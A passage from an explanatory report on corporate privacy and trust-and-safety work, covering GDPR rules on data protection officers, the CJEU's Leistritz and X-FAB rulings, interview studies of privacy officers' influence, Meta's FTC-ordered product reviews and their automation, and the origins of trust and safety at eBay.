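Backups need a different method, since editing an old backup can damage it. A common solution is to encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy that key when the data is due for deletion. The backup stays intact, but nobody can read that customer's part of it. The engineer also has to stop the program from deleting files that a court has ordered the company to keep, and arrange for the supplier to delete its data. To test the whole process, the engineer can create a project about a fictitious patient with a very unusual name, delete it, and search every system for the name thirty-one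 days later.

Once this program runs, it deletes data whether or not anyone from the privacy team attends the launch meeting. The engineer has changed the product without having the authority to block it. But someone else usually sets the expiry date. If the product manager wants to keep summaries for seven years because they might be useful, the program will keep them that long.

### What European law gives the data protection officer

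The rules on data protection officers are in Articles 37 to 39 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which took effect in May 2018.

Article 37 requires public authorities, except courts doing judicial work, to appoint a data protection officer. A private company must appoint one if its core activities require it to monitor people regularly and systematically on a large scale, or consist of large-scale processing of criminal records or sensitive data such as health records. The duty covers both companies that decide how to use personal data and those that process it for customers, as many software vendors do. A company that provides a hospital booking system almost certainly needs an officer. The invented company could argue that it sells project management software and that patients' names appear in its customers' files only incidentally.

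The officer needs expert knowledge of data protection law and practice but does not need a licence. A group of companies can share one officer, and a small firm can hire one from outside.

Article 38 requires the company to involve the data protection officer "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue that concerns personal data. The company must provide the resources the officer needs, including access to the data and to the operations that use it. Nobody may instruct the officer on how to do the job, and the company may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. Members of the public can contact the officer about their data.

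No AI specialist at the invented company has guarantees this strong. The officer would have heard about the summary assistant in June, could have demanded to see which files it read, and could have told the chief executive in person that the salary leak was unlawful.

The chief executive could then have launched it anyway. Article 39 lists the officer's tasks: to inform and advise the company, monitor its compliance, advise on impact assessments "where requested", cooperate with the regulator and act as its contact point. The list does not include approving or refusing products. On the scale of authority, the officer has an advisory role, with a guaranteed hearing and a short route for escalation, but no power to stop a launch.

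The officer's advice carries some extra weight because the officer is in contact with the regulator, which can fine a company or order it to stop using data. European regulators also recommend that a company record its reasons when it rejects the officer's advice, a task most executives would rather avoid. However, the officer does not share the company's liability. *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)*, a guide by the German lawyer Thomas Helbing, describes someone who monitors and advises but isn't responsible for data protection. The officer is therefore spared the worry about personal liability that security chiefs had after the Sullivan and Brown cases, but also can't cite such liability as a reason to withhold a signature.

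### Leistritz: dismissal for another reason

A company that wants to remove an officer for being awkward is unlikely to say so. In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), a case decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the employer cited a reorganisation as its reason for dismissing its officer.

Leistritz, a German engineering company, hired a head of legal affairs in January 2018 and made her its data protection officer on 1 February. It gave her notice in July because it planned to outsource its legal and data protection work. If a company was legally required to have a data protection officer, German law at the time allowed it to dismiss that officer only for "just cause", meaning facts serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. The lower courts ruled the dismissal invalid because a reorganisation was not just cause. Leistritz appealed, and Germany's Federal Labour Court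 asked the CJEU whether a country may give officers stronger protection than the GDPR does.

The CJEU said that a country may give data protection officers more protection against dismissal than the GDPR does, as long as companies can still remove an officer who lacks the necessary qualifications or fails to do the job properly. The GDPR itself forbids only dismissals connected with the officer's tasks, because that rule is meant to keep the officer independent, and it does not regulate the rest of the employment relationship.

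An officer protected only by the GDPR therefore has to show that they were dismissed because of their work. If the company abolishes the post six weeks after a quarrel about a product, the officer may have a good case, but the company can say it was restructuring. The German rule avoided this argument by making the employer's motive largely irrelevant.

German officers may lose some of that protection. Germany has required officers in many more companies than the GDPR does. At the time of the Leistritz case, the requirement covered any firm with at least ten people regularly engaged in automated processing of personal data. In December 2025 the federal chancellor and the heads of the state governments decided to abolish the national duty and rely on Article 37 alone. The officers' professional association, BvD, objected in its *Stellungnahme zur Streichung der DSB Benennung* (2025) that companies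 would keep all their other privacy duties, that responsibility would fall on management alone, and that managers would pay outside lawyers instead. The association has an interest in keeping the duty, since its members would lose work without it. But the stronger German protection against dismissal applies only where the law requires the appointment, so many officers would lose it even if their employers chose to keep them.

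### X-FAB: one person, two jobs

*X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023) dealt with the opposite problem, an officer whose other duties may have made him unsuitable. FC had worked for X-FAB, a chipmaker, since 1993 and chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees. In 2015 X-FAB, its parent and the group's other German subsidiaries each appointed him data protection officer. The companies removed him from the post in December 2017 at the request of Thuringia's data protection authority, and repeated the dismissal as a precaution on the day the GDPR took effect. He sued and won in the lower courts.

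The CJEU held that a conflict of interests may exist if a data protection officer's other duties involve deciding the objectives and methods of processing personal data, since the officer is supposed to review those decisions independently. National courts must assess each case individually, including how the company is organised. The court also ruled that a country's extra protection against dismissal cannot keep an officer in post when a conflict prevents independent work.

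Germany's Federal Labour Court then applied the test in *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2023), deciding that nobody can properly hold both posts and that X-FAB was entitled to remove FC. DLA Piper's *Dismissal of a company data protection officer* explains that the posts conflict because a works council handles employees' data itself, and sometimes decides which data to process and how. Norway's regulator followed similar reasoning when it imposed a fine of 4 million kroner, according to Mondaq's *DPOs can wear many hats but not all*.

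The test matters most in small firms, where one person often does several jobs. An officer who also runs the IT department will probably fail it. An officer who takes on AI governance can advise on the summary assistant, but someone else should decide which files it may read.

Lawmakers could have given the officer a veto and still left product decisions to someone else. Refusing a plan is different from choosing one, and Microsoft's security advisers could hold a product without designing it. The same reasoning is therefore a weaker defence of the officer's lack of a veto than it seems, even though a person who approves a feature's design may later have to judge whether that design was lawful.

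### How officers rate their own influence

In 2023, 25 European regulators asked organisations and their data protection officers how these rules worked in practice. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the regulators together, published the results in *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). Most officers said that their organisations consulted them in most cases, gave them enough information and followed their opinions "quite well". Most also thought they had the means to do the job. The board was still concerned about officers who lacked resources, independence or access to top management, and about organisations that had not appointed an officer when they had to.

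The replies probably make the organisations look better than they are. IAPP's *EDPB coordinated enforcement sheds light on DPO compliance* reports that the regulators contacted 61,962 organisations and officers and received 17,490 replies, a little over a quarter. Only 2,382 of the replies came from officers. An organisation that ignores its officer has little reason to fill in a questionnaire from an authority that can fine it. An officer may also say truthfully that managers follow most of the officer's opinions, if most of those opinions concern minor matters such as the wording of a consent form.

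### The case that privacy officers gained influence

Two groups of interviews support opposite conclusions. In the more hopeful group, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders in the field for *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). They later interviewed officers in Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom for a book, and told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that they had also interviewed regulators, as well as engineers in the same firms.

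The American officers treated the law as a minimum. They described their task as keeping customers' trust by working out what customers expected and avoiding uses of data that would surprise them. The most successful ones had influence with the chief executive and reported to the board. Most officers said that senior executives in the business units had primary responsibility for privacy, and some companies placed trained privacy staff in each unit.

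Bamberger and Mulligan explain this partly by the vagueness of American law. In 1994, Smith had blamed vagueness for companies' neglect of privacy, so vagueness alone can't be the reason. The difference by 2011 was that the Federal Trade Commission had become an active regulator, breach laws had brought bad publicity, and advocates and journalists were watching. A company can ignore a vague rule that nobody enforces, but if a regulator may extend the rule in its next case, the company needs someone who can guess what the regulator will require next, and that person has a reason to ask for more than the legal minimum. Some of the officers owed their posts to enforcement actions against their employers. The Commission can go further, as when it ordered Facebook, now Meta, to review new products for privacy before release.

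The European comparison gave some support to this account. According to its publisher's summary, Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground* found that companies in France and Spain, where the law was more rule-bound, tended to develop compliance processes instead of building privacy into their practices. German officers resembled the American ones, even though Germany had required companies to appoint data protection officers since the 1970s, so detailed rules about the post itself apparently did no harm.

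### The case that their work became paperwork

For *Designing Without Privacy*, the legal scholar and sociologist Ari Waldman interviewed forty technologists and lawyers in the American technology industry. Many of the engineers thought of privacy as giving users notice, or as encryption. Few remembered ever meeting one-to-one with a privacy professional about their work. They made decisions about personal data case by case, often putting speed and efficiency first. The products reflected the engineers' idea of privacy because engineers built them.

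*Privacy Law's False Promise* extends the criticism to privacy professionals. Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy staff and executives at firms that sell compliance software, watched product demonstrations and attended the profession's conferences and webinars. He draws on Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity, which she developed from American laws against workplace discrimination. In this theory, companies end up shaping the meaning of the laws that are supposed to control them.

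The process begins when legislators pass a vague law, or one that mainly requires procedures. A company's staff then decide what the law means, and they tend to focus on risks to the company, such as lawsuits, rather than harm to customers. They create policies, training courses, audits and assessment forms to reduce those risks. Managers come to regard the forms as compliance, and eventually judges and regulators accept them as evidence that the company obeyed the law. This goes further than decoupling as Meyer and Rowan described it, because the paperwork changes the law as well as hiding what the company does.

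Waldman's *Industry Unbound* (2021) draws on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and field observation. According to a review in Jotwell, it depicts well-meaning, well-trained privacy staff whose employers limit their influence and direct their work towards collecting more data.

In Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), Waldman called assessments, audits and the like "really just window dressing", and a privacy lawyer replied that it was wrong to conclude that assessments do not work. Grover's *Encoding Privacy* cites a large body of later research, mostly from computer science, which found that the GDPR and California's privacy law fail to deliver the protection they promise. This partly supports Waldman, but privacy officers can still improve products even when a law falls well short of its promises.

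### What would decide between them

The two accounts conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers with a reputation for success, who had every reason to describe their influence favorably. Waldman recruited some engineers through other interviewees and some more widely, and warned that forty people could support only modest conclusions. A chief privacy officer may sincerely tell the board about customers' trust while an engineer at the same company has never met anyone from the privacy team. Waldman also found that companies that had faced strong regulatory action were better at building privacy into design, which is close to what Bamberger and Mulligan would predict.

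The main remaining disagreement is over whether regulators examine the product itself or accept written assessments. A privacy officer can argue for changing a product that the regulator will examine, but the company needs only the assessments if the regulator will accept them.

To settle this, a researcher would need to go beyond interviews and trace a year's features from the privacy team's comments to the shipped versions, as an investigator would trace the salary leak, but across a random sample of companies. The most informative features would be those where privacy costs the company money. A privacy officer getting an old log deleted would fit both accounts, but only the hopeful one implies that officers regularly persuade companies to give up data that brings in revenue, such as a record of users' movements that advertisers would pay for.

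In November 2019, Germany raised the threshold at which firms must appoint a data protection officer from ten people engaged in processing personal data to twenty. Researchers could treat this as a natural experiment by comparing firms just above and below the new threshold, before and after the change, and counting the trackers on their websites or the complaints against them. If firms that dropped their officers began to collect more data, that would suggest the officers had been useful. Waldman's account would gain support if only the paperwork shrank. Many small firms may have kept their officers, which would make any effect harder to detect, but the comparison would still be better evidence than officers' own opinions.

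On current evidence, privacy officers most likely have real influence in companies where a regulator is active and the officer has access to senior leadership, and much less elsewhere. Neither set of interviews can show how many companies meet both conditions.

### Smaller teams in 2026

Even a well-placed officer needs people to read designs and build deletion programs. ISACA's sixth annual privacy survey, *State of Privacy 2026* (2026), suggests that privacy teams are shrinking. More than 1,800 privacy professionals responded, and the median team had five people, down from eight a year earlier.

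ISACA reports that 65 per cent of respondents found their job more stressful than five years earlier. They most often blamed the speed of technological change (71 per cent), followed by compliance (62 per cent) and a shortage of resources (61 per cent). Forty-three per cent said their privacy budget was underfunded, and 36 per cent thought it was appropriate. Half expected a budget cut in the next twelve months, and 22 per cent expected an increase.

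Technical privacy staff seem to be scarcer than legal and compliance staff. Of the respondents, 47 per cent said they had too few technical privacy staff, while 37 per cent said they had too few legal and compliance staff. Fifty-eight per cent said their organisation always or frequently considered privacy from the start when building new applications, down from 62 per cent in 2025. Yet 56 per cent told ISACA that their board gave privacy adequate priority. A board may support privacy and still cut its budget in the same year, particularly if it is cutting budgets across the organisation.

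ISACA surveyed its own community, which is not a random sample of companies or privacy staff. Its members lean towards audit and security, and lawyers who belong only to the IAPP may work in quite different teams. A fall from eight to five in one year is so steep that a change in who answered probably explains part of it, and such a change could easily explain a shift of four percentage points. ISACA also sells training and a privacy engineering certificate, so it benefits when employers worry about a lack of skills. Headcounts from the same companies over several years would be more reliable evidence.

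If privacy teams are shrinking, the timing is awkward. *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) describes organisations that increasingly govern privacy, security and AI together. European companies have a legal duty to give a data protection officer the resources the job requires. An American chief privacy officer whose team falls from eight people to five usually has no such legal protection and has to raise the cut with the finance department.

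## Meta's product risk review: from regulator's order to automation

Privacy staff at Meta have much stronger legal backing than most of their counterparts at other American companies. An order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires Meta to review every new product for privacy risks before release, and the company cannot remove its senior privacy officer for products without the consent of independent directors. Meta still set out in 2025 to automate most of these reviews, and then cut its risk staff.

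### The 2019 settlement

In 2012 the FTC ordered Facebook, now Meta, to stop misleading users about privacy. In July 2019 it accused the company of breaking that order, mainly by letting outside apps collect data about users' friends, even friends who had chosen stricter settings. Facebook settled for $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue, without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC (2019) described the penalty as almost 20 times the largest previous one worldwide for a privacy or data security failure. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement.

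Facebook also accepted a new order lasting at least 20 years, which took effect in April 2020 after a federal judge approved the settlement. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires the company to conduct a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice. The review assesses the risks to users' data, the safeguards, and whether users get enough notice. The company then records whether it approved the proposal, approved it with conditions, or rejected it.

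Products that carry a material risk, such as those aimed at minors or using health or biometric data, need a longer written report. It must list every known safeguard the company decided not to use and explain why. A product manager who turns down a suggestion to collect less data therefore leaves a record that outsiders may read.

Those outsiders include an independent assessor, who receives the reports every quarter, and the FTC, which can ask for them. The assessor examines the whole privacy programme every two years and may not rely mainly on management's word. The company must designate compliance officers, including its chief privacy officer for products. Only a majority of a committee of independent directors can remove these officers. They and the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, certify each quarter that the programme complies with the order. The FTC warned that they could personally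 face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification.

A product manager could no longer treat the review as optional. Launching without one would breach the order, and Zuckerberg could not honestly sign the next certificate if he knew of a serious breach that the company had neither corrected nor disclosed.

Even so, the order does not expressly forbid the company to release a product that reviewers have rejected. For each product it releases, the company must record the reviewers' "decision or recommendation", and the order lists rejection as an example. Releasing a rejected product might still breach the separate duty to control material risks. The order created a mandatory review with unusually good records, and Meta itself gave reviewers the power to block releases. According to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (May 2025), updates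 could not go out to users until risk assessors had approved them.

### The assessor's first report

The first assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, reported in June 2021 on the programme's first six months. Protiviti found that Facebook had put the foundations in place but that "substantial additional work" remained, according to the executive summary described in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* (Swift, 2021). One weakness was that the company had not fully established independent standards and oversight. Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for products, reported to the chief technology officer, who reported to Zuckerberg.

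Protiviti also observed that in nearly all effective privacy programmes, product teams carry out the daily checks on their own products. Another passage apparently urged Facebook to adopt AI and other automation faster, although Swift had to infer this because the company and the FTC had removed the details. In its covering letter to the FTC, Facebook (2021) promised to make its privacy organisation an "independent compliance function" and to use more technology-based solutions.

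The regulator had therefore seen a plan that included automation four years before the cuts. This suggests that the change in political climate in 2025 was not Meta's only reason for automating, though a promise to use more technology is much weaker than a plan to automate nine reviews in ten.

Protti (2021) wrote publicly in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the settlement had improved virtually every aspect of the company's approach to privacy. Outsiders had little means of checking this. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reported that the rest of Protiviti's 230 pages was so heavily redacted that even a count of documents was missing.

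### A review before and after 2025

If Instagram's engineers wanted to show teenagers which of their friends were nearby, under the old process staff had to gather information about the feature and complete a standard form before a review could begin. This often took experts hours, Protti writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*, which Meta published in March 2026.

Reviewers then discussed how the feature might go wrong. They might have asked whether strangers a teenager had accepted as followers could also see the teenager's location. They could have approved the feature on condition that it stayed off by default and showed a town instead of a street. If the team had refused to show only the town, the written report would have had to include the reason. The feature would have shipped only after the reviewers approved it.

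NPR obtained internal documents describing the new process. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision", which identifies the risk areas and the requirements the team must meet. The team itself confirms that it has met them and can then launch. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or whose teams want more advice, but the product team decides whether to ask for that review.

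The team building the location feature would report that the feature used location and that some users were under 18. The system might require the feature to stay off by default. Whether anyone considered the stranger would depend on the questionnaire, the system and the risks the team could think of.

According to the documents, Meta would soon automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it audited them, and that human experts still handled "novel and complex issues". Yet the documents also showed that the company was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and what Meta calls integrity, which includes violent content and falsehoods. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that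 privacy teams might also lose their authority to delay launches, which would leave them with a more advisory role. Decisions about products and data in the European Union were to stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

The FTC's order never covered all of these reviews. It also uses the word "integrity", but there the word means protecting data from unauthorised destruction, corruption or falsification. A reviewer who worried that a feature would spread falsehoods could rely only on Meta's own policy, which Meta could change whenever it liked.

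### The cuts of October 2025

On 23 October 2025 Meta told its risk organisation that it was eliminating jobs. In an internal memo seen by Business Insider, Protti attributed the cuts to the move from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent and automated process, and said the company no longer needed as many roles in some areas (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). The cuts affected product risk programme managers, a shared services team and a group working on security and privacy.

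Protti gave no number. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* repeated reports of more than 100 layoffs. According to CPO Magazine, sources told The New York Times that Meta was dismissing or reassigning at least 100 privacy compliance staff, so some of them may have stayed at the company. Meta declined to say how many people it had laid off or how many still worked on privacy compliance, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* (2025), so it is not possible to tell what share of the team was cut.

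### Fixed rules or an AI model

Meta's descriptions of the technology have varied. In May 2025, NPR reported an AI-driven decision. In June, Rob Sherman, who works on privacy compliance and AI policy at Meta, wrote on LinkedIn about a tool that flagged the legal and policy requirements for each product. According to CPO Magazine's summary of the post, the tool took no part in risk decisions and mainly saved experts time. Both accounts may describe the same tool, since a team that instantly receives a list of requirements will see it as a decision. Protti's October memo referred to automation and technology in general terms. By March 2026 he was describing AI that does the first pass in most cases.

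With fixed rules, experts make the decisions in advance. They might write a rule that any feature collecting teenagers' locations must be off by default. The same answers always produce the same requirements, and an auditor can read the rule. The tool fails if the team gives a wrong answer or if the feature is too new to have a rule.

An AI model can also read the design documents and the code, so it might notice that the location feature sends data to a system not listed in the questionnaire. But it can miss a requirement or invent one, and an auditor has to test it on many projects to learn how often. Keith Enright, a former chief privacy officer at Google, told Bloomberg Government that companies need controls for the risks these tools create, including false information.

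At the invented company, a questionnaire would probably have asked whether the summary assistant gave anyone access to new data. The product manager would have honestly answered no, and a fixed rule would have let the assistant pass with the salary leak undetected. A model reading the code, or a human reviewer who asked for a demonstration, might have detected that the assistant searched with the program's permissions.

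If Sherman's description is right, the tool replaced mostly clerical work, whereas a system that approves products also replaces the reviewer's judgment. Meta has not published how many of its decisions fall into each category.

### Meta's case for automation

Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and hundreds of data protection laws worldwide keep changing. Two tired reviewers may well treat the same feature differently. Protti wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". He argues that AI applies the company's standards more consistently, fills in the forms, and checks proposals and code while engineers are still writing them. Experts verify its work and concentrate on the hardest cases.

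This case is strongest on timing, because a tool that examines the first version of the code can prompt a redesign while redesigning is still easy. Microsoft assigned its security advisers at the planning stage for a similar reason, but no company could afford to assign one to every small change.

Some outsiders partly accept the case for automation. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that companies need more AI if they want both speed and quality, as long as people check the systems. Ben Brook, who runs the privacy software company Transcend, told Bloomberg Government that a well-built system can match or outperform people in privacy reviews, while a poorly built one will "just produce garbage". Brook has a commercial interest, but his customers include companies much smaller than Meta, and an automated first pass would be an improvement for a firm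 with no privacy reviewer.

However, Meta's evidence is thin. In a March account, Protti claims "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no error rate, no figure for how often experts overrule the AI, and no comparison with human reviewers. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* includes a spokesperson's figure of more than $8 billion invested in the privacy programme, but this measures only spending.

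The layoffs also weaken the claim about experts. If Meta conducted 30,000 reviews a year and automated 27,000, the same reviewers would have ten times as long for each of the remaining 3,000. But Meta also cut staff, so the increase would be smaller.

### The critics' case

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers, who fill in the questionnaires, are not privacy experts and that the company judges them mainly on other things, including how quickly they launch products. He had seen earlier self-assessments turn into box-checking that missed significant risks.

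Microsoft faced the same problem of teams labelling their own risks, and handled it by re-examining bugs that product teams had relabelled as harmless. At Meta, a team that describes its project as routine, even honestly, may never meet a reviewer. If 1% of those 27,000 automated cases needed human review, 270 risky projects a year would go without it. Audits could catch some of them, but usually after launch.

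In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that AI can only repeat patterns from earlier reviews. It would therefore copy Meta's past approvals, overlook new risks and miss the social setting in which people use a product. They add that automation is convenient for Meta because it removes employees who might object or become whistleblowers.

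The first claim is too strong. An AI model can suggest a risk that appears in no earlier review, particularly if someone asks it how a stalker would use the feature. Human reviewers also learn from what their employer has approved before. One of Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji's own examples shows this. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist approved internal rules that once allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children.

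The argument about objectors is harder to answer. According to the same article, some employees did object to giving minors access to romantic chatbots. Zuckerberg largely ignored them, but journalists and the public later learned that they had warned him. An AI reviewer can put a warning in a file, but it can't resign over it and won't mention it to a colleague on the privacy committee's staff.

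A fair test would give a random sample of projects to both the automated system and a group of experts who could not see the system's answers. The experts could then count the serious risks that each side missed. Meta already audits its automated decisions, so it probably has some of this information.

### What the order protects

The order lists what the review must assess and record, but it does not require a person to conduct it. It also directs the company to adjust its programme for "new or more efficient technological or operational methods". Meta can therefore plausibly present the automation as compliance.

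The order also protects very few of Meta's employees. It makes the assessor and the directors on the privacy committee harder to remove, but the only employees it protects in this way are the designated compliance officers. One of those officers, Protti, announced the cuts, and the reviewers working under him had no such protection. European law likewise protects the data protection officer but not the officer's staff.

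Still, the privacy review can continue after the people who run it leave. Meta can't abolish it before 2040 unless someone changes the order, and until then someone must produce the reports and the assessor must read them. No comparable order covered Meta's Responsible AI unit, which the company dissolved in 2023.

The order guaranteed that a review took place, but not that the reviewers asked good questions. Meta's reviewers had influence because products needed their approval and because they could think of problems the product team had missed. Once software could issue the approval, the reviewers had to show that their judgment was worth paying for. Wilensky's warning about easily programmed knowledge fits the routine part of their work well.

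The order lets Zuckerberg base his quarterly certificate on his own knowledge, his subordinates' certificates, summaries of the reviews and reports of data incidents. If the automated review misses a risk, the summary will omit it, and every executive can still sign in good faith. A regulator that wanted to preserve independent judgment could require people outside the product team to re-examine a random sample of automated approvals, and give them the right to suspend a product.

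### The regulator's next look

Neither the FTC nor the assessor seems to have commented publicly on the automation. Bloomberg Government found little precedent for how regulators treat automated tools at a company under such an order, though one lawyer expected the company, rather than a software vendor, to remain responsible.

The FTC has instead spent years in a dispute over whether it can tighten the order, and its proposed changes have never taken effect. In May 2023 it cited the assessor's finding of "several gaps and weaknesses" and proposed to stop Meta making money from the data of users under 18, as IAPP's *FTC moves to ban Meta from profiting off data of users* reported. It also wanted to bar every new product until an outside assessor confirmed that the privacy programme had no weaknesses, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*.

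Meta argued that only a federal court could change the settlement. An appeals court ruled in May 2025 that the lower court had to consider this argument, and the FTC paused its own proceedings that August (Hughes, 2025, *FTC pauses administrative case against Meta as court decides agency's authority*). Meta's lawyer was still making this argument to the judge on 12 November 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

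In October 2026 a New Mexico state judge ordered Meta to pay a far larger sum, $25 billion, for lying to the public about its data privacy practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. As in the cases against Joe Sullivan and Timothy Brown, the liability came from statements to outsiders, not from how the company reviewed its products.

The assessor's next two-year report should cover the automated reviews. Under the order's timetable, the current period runs from April 2025, when Meta was introducing the new process, to April 2027. If Meta revises a safeguard during that time, the assessor must judge the new version separately. The FTC should receive the report by about July 2027, but the public may see only another heavily redacted copy.

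## Trust and safety: from fraud teams to a recognised occupation

Meta's privacy and risk reviewers examined features before release, whereas trust and safety staff mostly deal with how people abuse features afterwards. The occupation began in the late 1990s with work on fraud at an online auction site. It now has an association, a conference and a journal, but several of its largest employers have been cutting trust and safety jobs since 2022.

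### Fraud on eBay

eBay was one of the first companies to use the name. In 1999 it issued a press release about its "SafeHarbor trust and safety program", which offered customer support and easy access to escrow, an arrangement in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. According to Cryst, Grossman and colleagues, in *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, "trust" meant users' trust in each other and in eBay, and "safety" meant keeping those users safe.

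Buyers on eBay paid strangers for goods they had never seen. Complaints about fraud in online auctions rose from about 100 in 1997 to nearly 11,000 in 2000, according to official figures in Harvard Law School's *Law Supply Demand*. The article profiles Rob Chesnut, a former federal prosecutor who joined eBay in 1999 as its third lawyer. He also had to deal with dangerous goods such as lawn darts, and got eBay to add a banned-products link to its site.

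In 2002 eBay put Chesnut in charge of a new "Rules, Trust and Safety" team, which looked for fraud before buyers paid. According to a University of Colorado Boulder biography, the full department dates from 2004, when Chesnut joined eBay's executive leadership team, and had more than 2,000 staff.

The department also settled an argument about who should police the site. eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, wanted users to watch one another, while its chief executive, Meg Whitman, wanted a "well-lit marketplace" that the company regulated. *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"* (Guarna, 2026) draws on internal and public company documents to argue that eBay reconciled the two by presenting its control over users as protection. Other large platforms later adopted the same approach.

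Guarna's account is less flattering than the profession's own, but both can be true. Fighting fraud served both eBay's users and its shareholders, because a cheated buyer may never come back. The interests of users and shareholders diverge more often on a social network, where an abusive post can attract a large audience and advertising with it.

### Moderation in bulk

Before the early 2000s, almost no technology company had a dedicated trust and safety team, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history from the Trust & Safety Professional Association. Many early teams existed partly to comply with laws on copyright and illegal content, so some grew out of legal departments. At Twitter, Alexander Macgillivray was both general counsel and head of trust and safety, according to Data & Society's *Origins of Trust and Safety*.

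Social media then produced far more material than lawyers could read. Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current and former trust and safety staff for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*. One of them, a manager they call Josh, recalled that around 2014 Islamic State's execution videos spread faster than moderators could remove them, because viewers downloaded and reposted each one. His team asked the engineers for a tool that would find every copy of a video so that moderators could delete the copies in bulk.

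Companies also hired more people. Facebook said in May 2017 that it would add 3,000 reviewers to the 4,500 it already had. Many moderators worked for contractors, often with low pay and quotas, and saw violent material every day. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health.

Software companies outside social media usually started their trust and safety teams later and with fewer people. In spring 2020, when strangers were breaking into video meetings, one of Zoom's trust and safety staff worried about falling ill because nobody else could do the job. Maxim, Parecki and Cornett write in *How to Build a Trust and Safety Team In a Year* that such teams "are most often born in a crisis". By then the company has to repair a product that people are already using.

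### An association without a licence

The association's origins go back to spring 2017, when Eric Goldman, a law professor, read a draft of the American bill that became FOSTA, a law making websites liable for some sex trafficking. In *A Pre-History of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA)*, Goldman recalls being stunned by how little the bill's drafters knew about how companies moderated content. A conference Goldman convened in 2018 made it clear that people in the field wanted more contact with one another, and the association followed in June 2020.

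TSPA's founding supporters included Facebook, Google and Twitter, but also Slack, Cloudflare, Airbnb and the company behind WordPress.com, according to the association's *New organizations dedicated to online trust and safety* (2020). The association promised not to lobby for them or anyone else. Its members are individuals, but employers helped pay for the launch, so it partly resembles the corporate professionalism that Kirkpatrick, Muzio and colleagues found among management consultants.

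The field has gone through several of Wilensky's steps quickly. TSPA estimates that more than 100,000 people do the work worldwide. Volunteers who work in the field write TSPA's free curriculum. KPMG's *Highlights from TrustCon 2023* reported that over 800 people attended TrustCon, the association's second annual conference, in July 2023. Stanford researchers launched a journal in 2021, partly because staff at small platforms could not afford academic subscriptions. Stanford also teaches a course on the subject, and Stamos (2026), in *An Introduction to Trust and Safety*, promises to tell its students what roles exist in industry. An international standard adopted the field's name in 2025.

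Trust and safety has not taken the steps towards becoming a profession that would give its members power over their employers. Shulruff and Menking conclude that it "does not yet meet the requirements of a profession", since it requires no particular education, training or licence. No professional body can bar someone from the work for approving a dangerous product, so members cannot refuse to sign off a feature on the grounds that they would lose their licence.

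It is also unclear what knowledge the occupation could claim as its own. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees had studied political science, social work, psychology, computer science and law, among other subjects. They described skills such as seeing both sides of a dispute, noticing their own biases and explaining one team's concerns to another. These skills are valuable, but managers in other departments can plausibly claim them too. This is the problem Wilensky described, of knowledge so general that laymen share it. The occupation has a stronger claim to knowledge of how abusers behave, because that knowledge comes from cases outsiders rarely see.

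Researchers also disagree about whom these staff serve. Shulruff and Menking found that the most common motive was protecting users. They cite an earlier study by Denyer Willis, which drew on 64 interviews and found that staff mainly focused on protecting their companies. Shulruff and Menking recruited at professional events and through referrals from interviewees, and all but two of their 47 interviewees still worked in technology, so they probably heard more from people committed to the field. The two motives may also be hard to separate, since the best way to get a safety measure approved is often to describe it as good for the company.

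### Who works near the product

Suppose fraudsters post fake jobs on a recruitment site and ask applicants for a "training deposit". Moderators, who may work for a contractor in another country, see the complaints first and remove the adverts one by one. An investigator notices that 400 employer accounts share three bank accounts. A policy writer drafts a rule against asking applicants for money, with an exception for genuine licence fees, and engineers build a system that detects similar adverts.

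All of that is enforcement, and the site would still let anyone open an employer account and message thousands of applicants within an hour. To change that, someone has to persuade the product team to verify employers before letting them send messages, which would also slow down honest customers and may reduce sign-ups.

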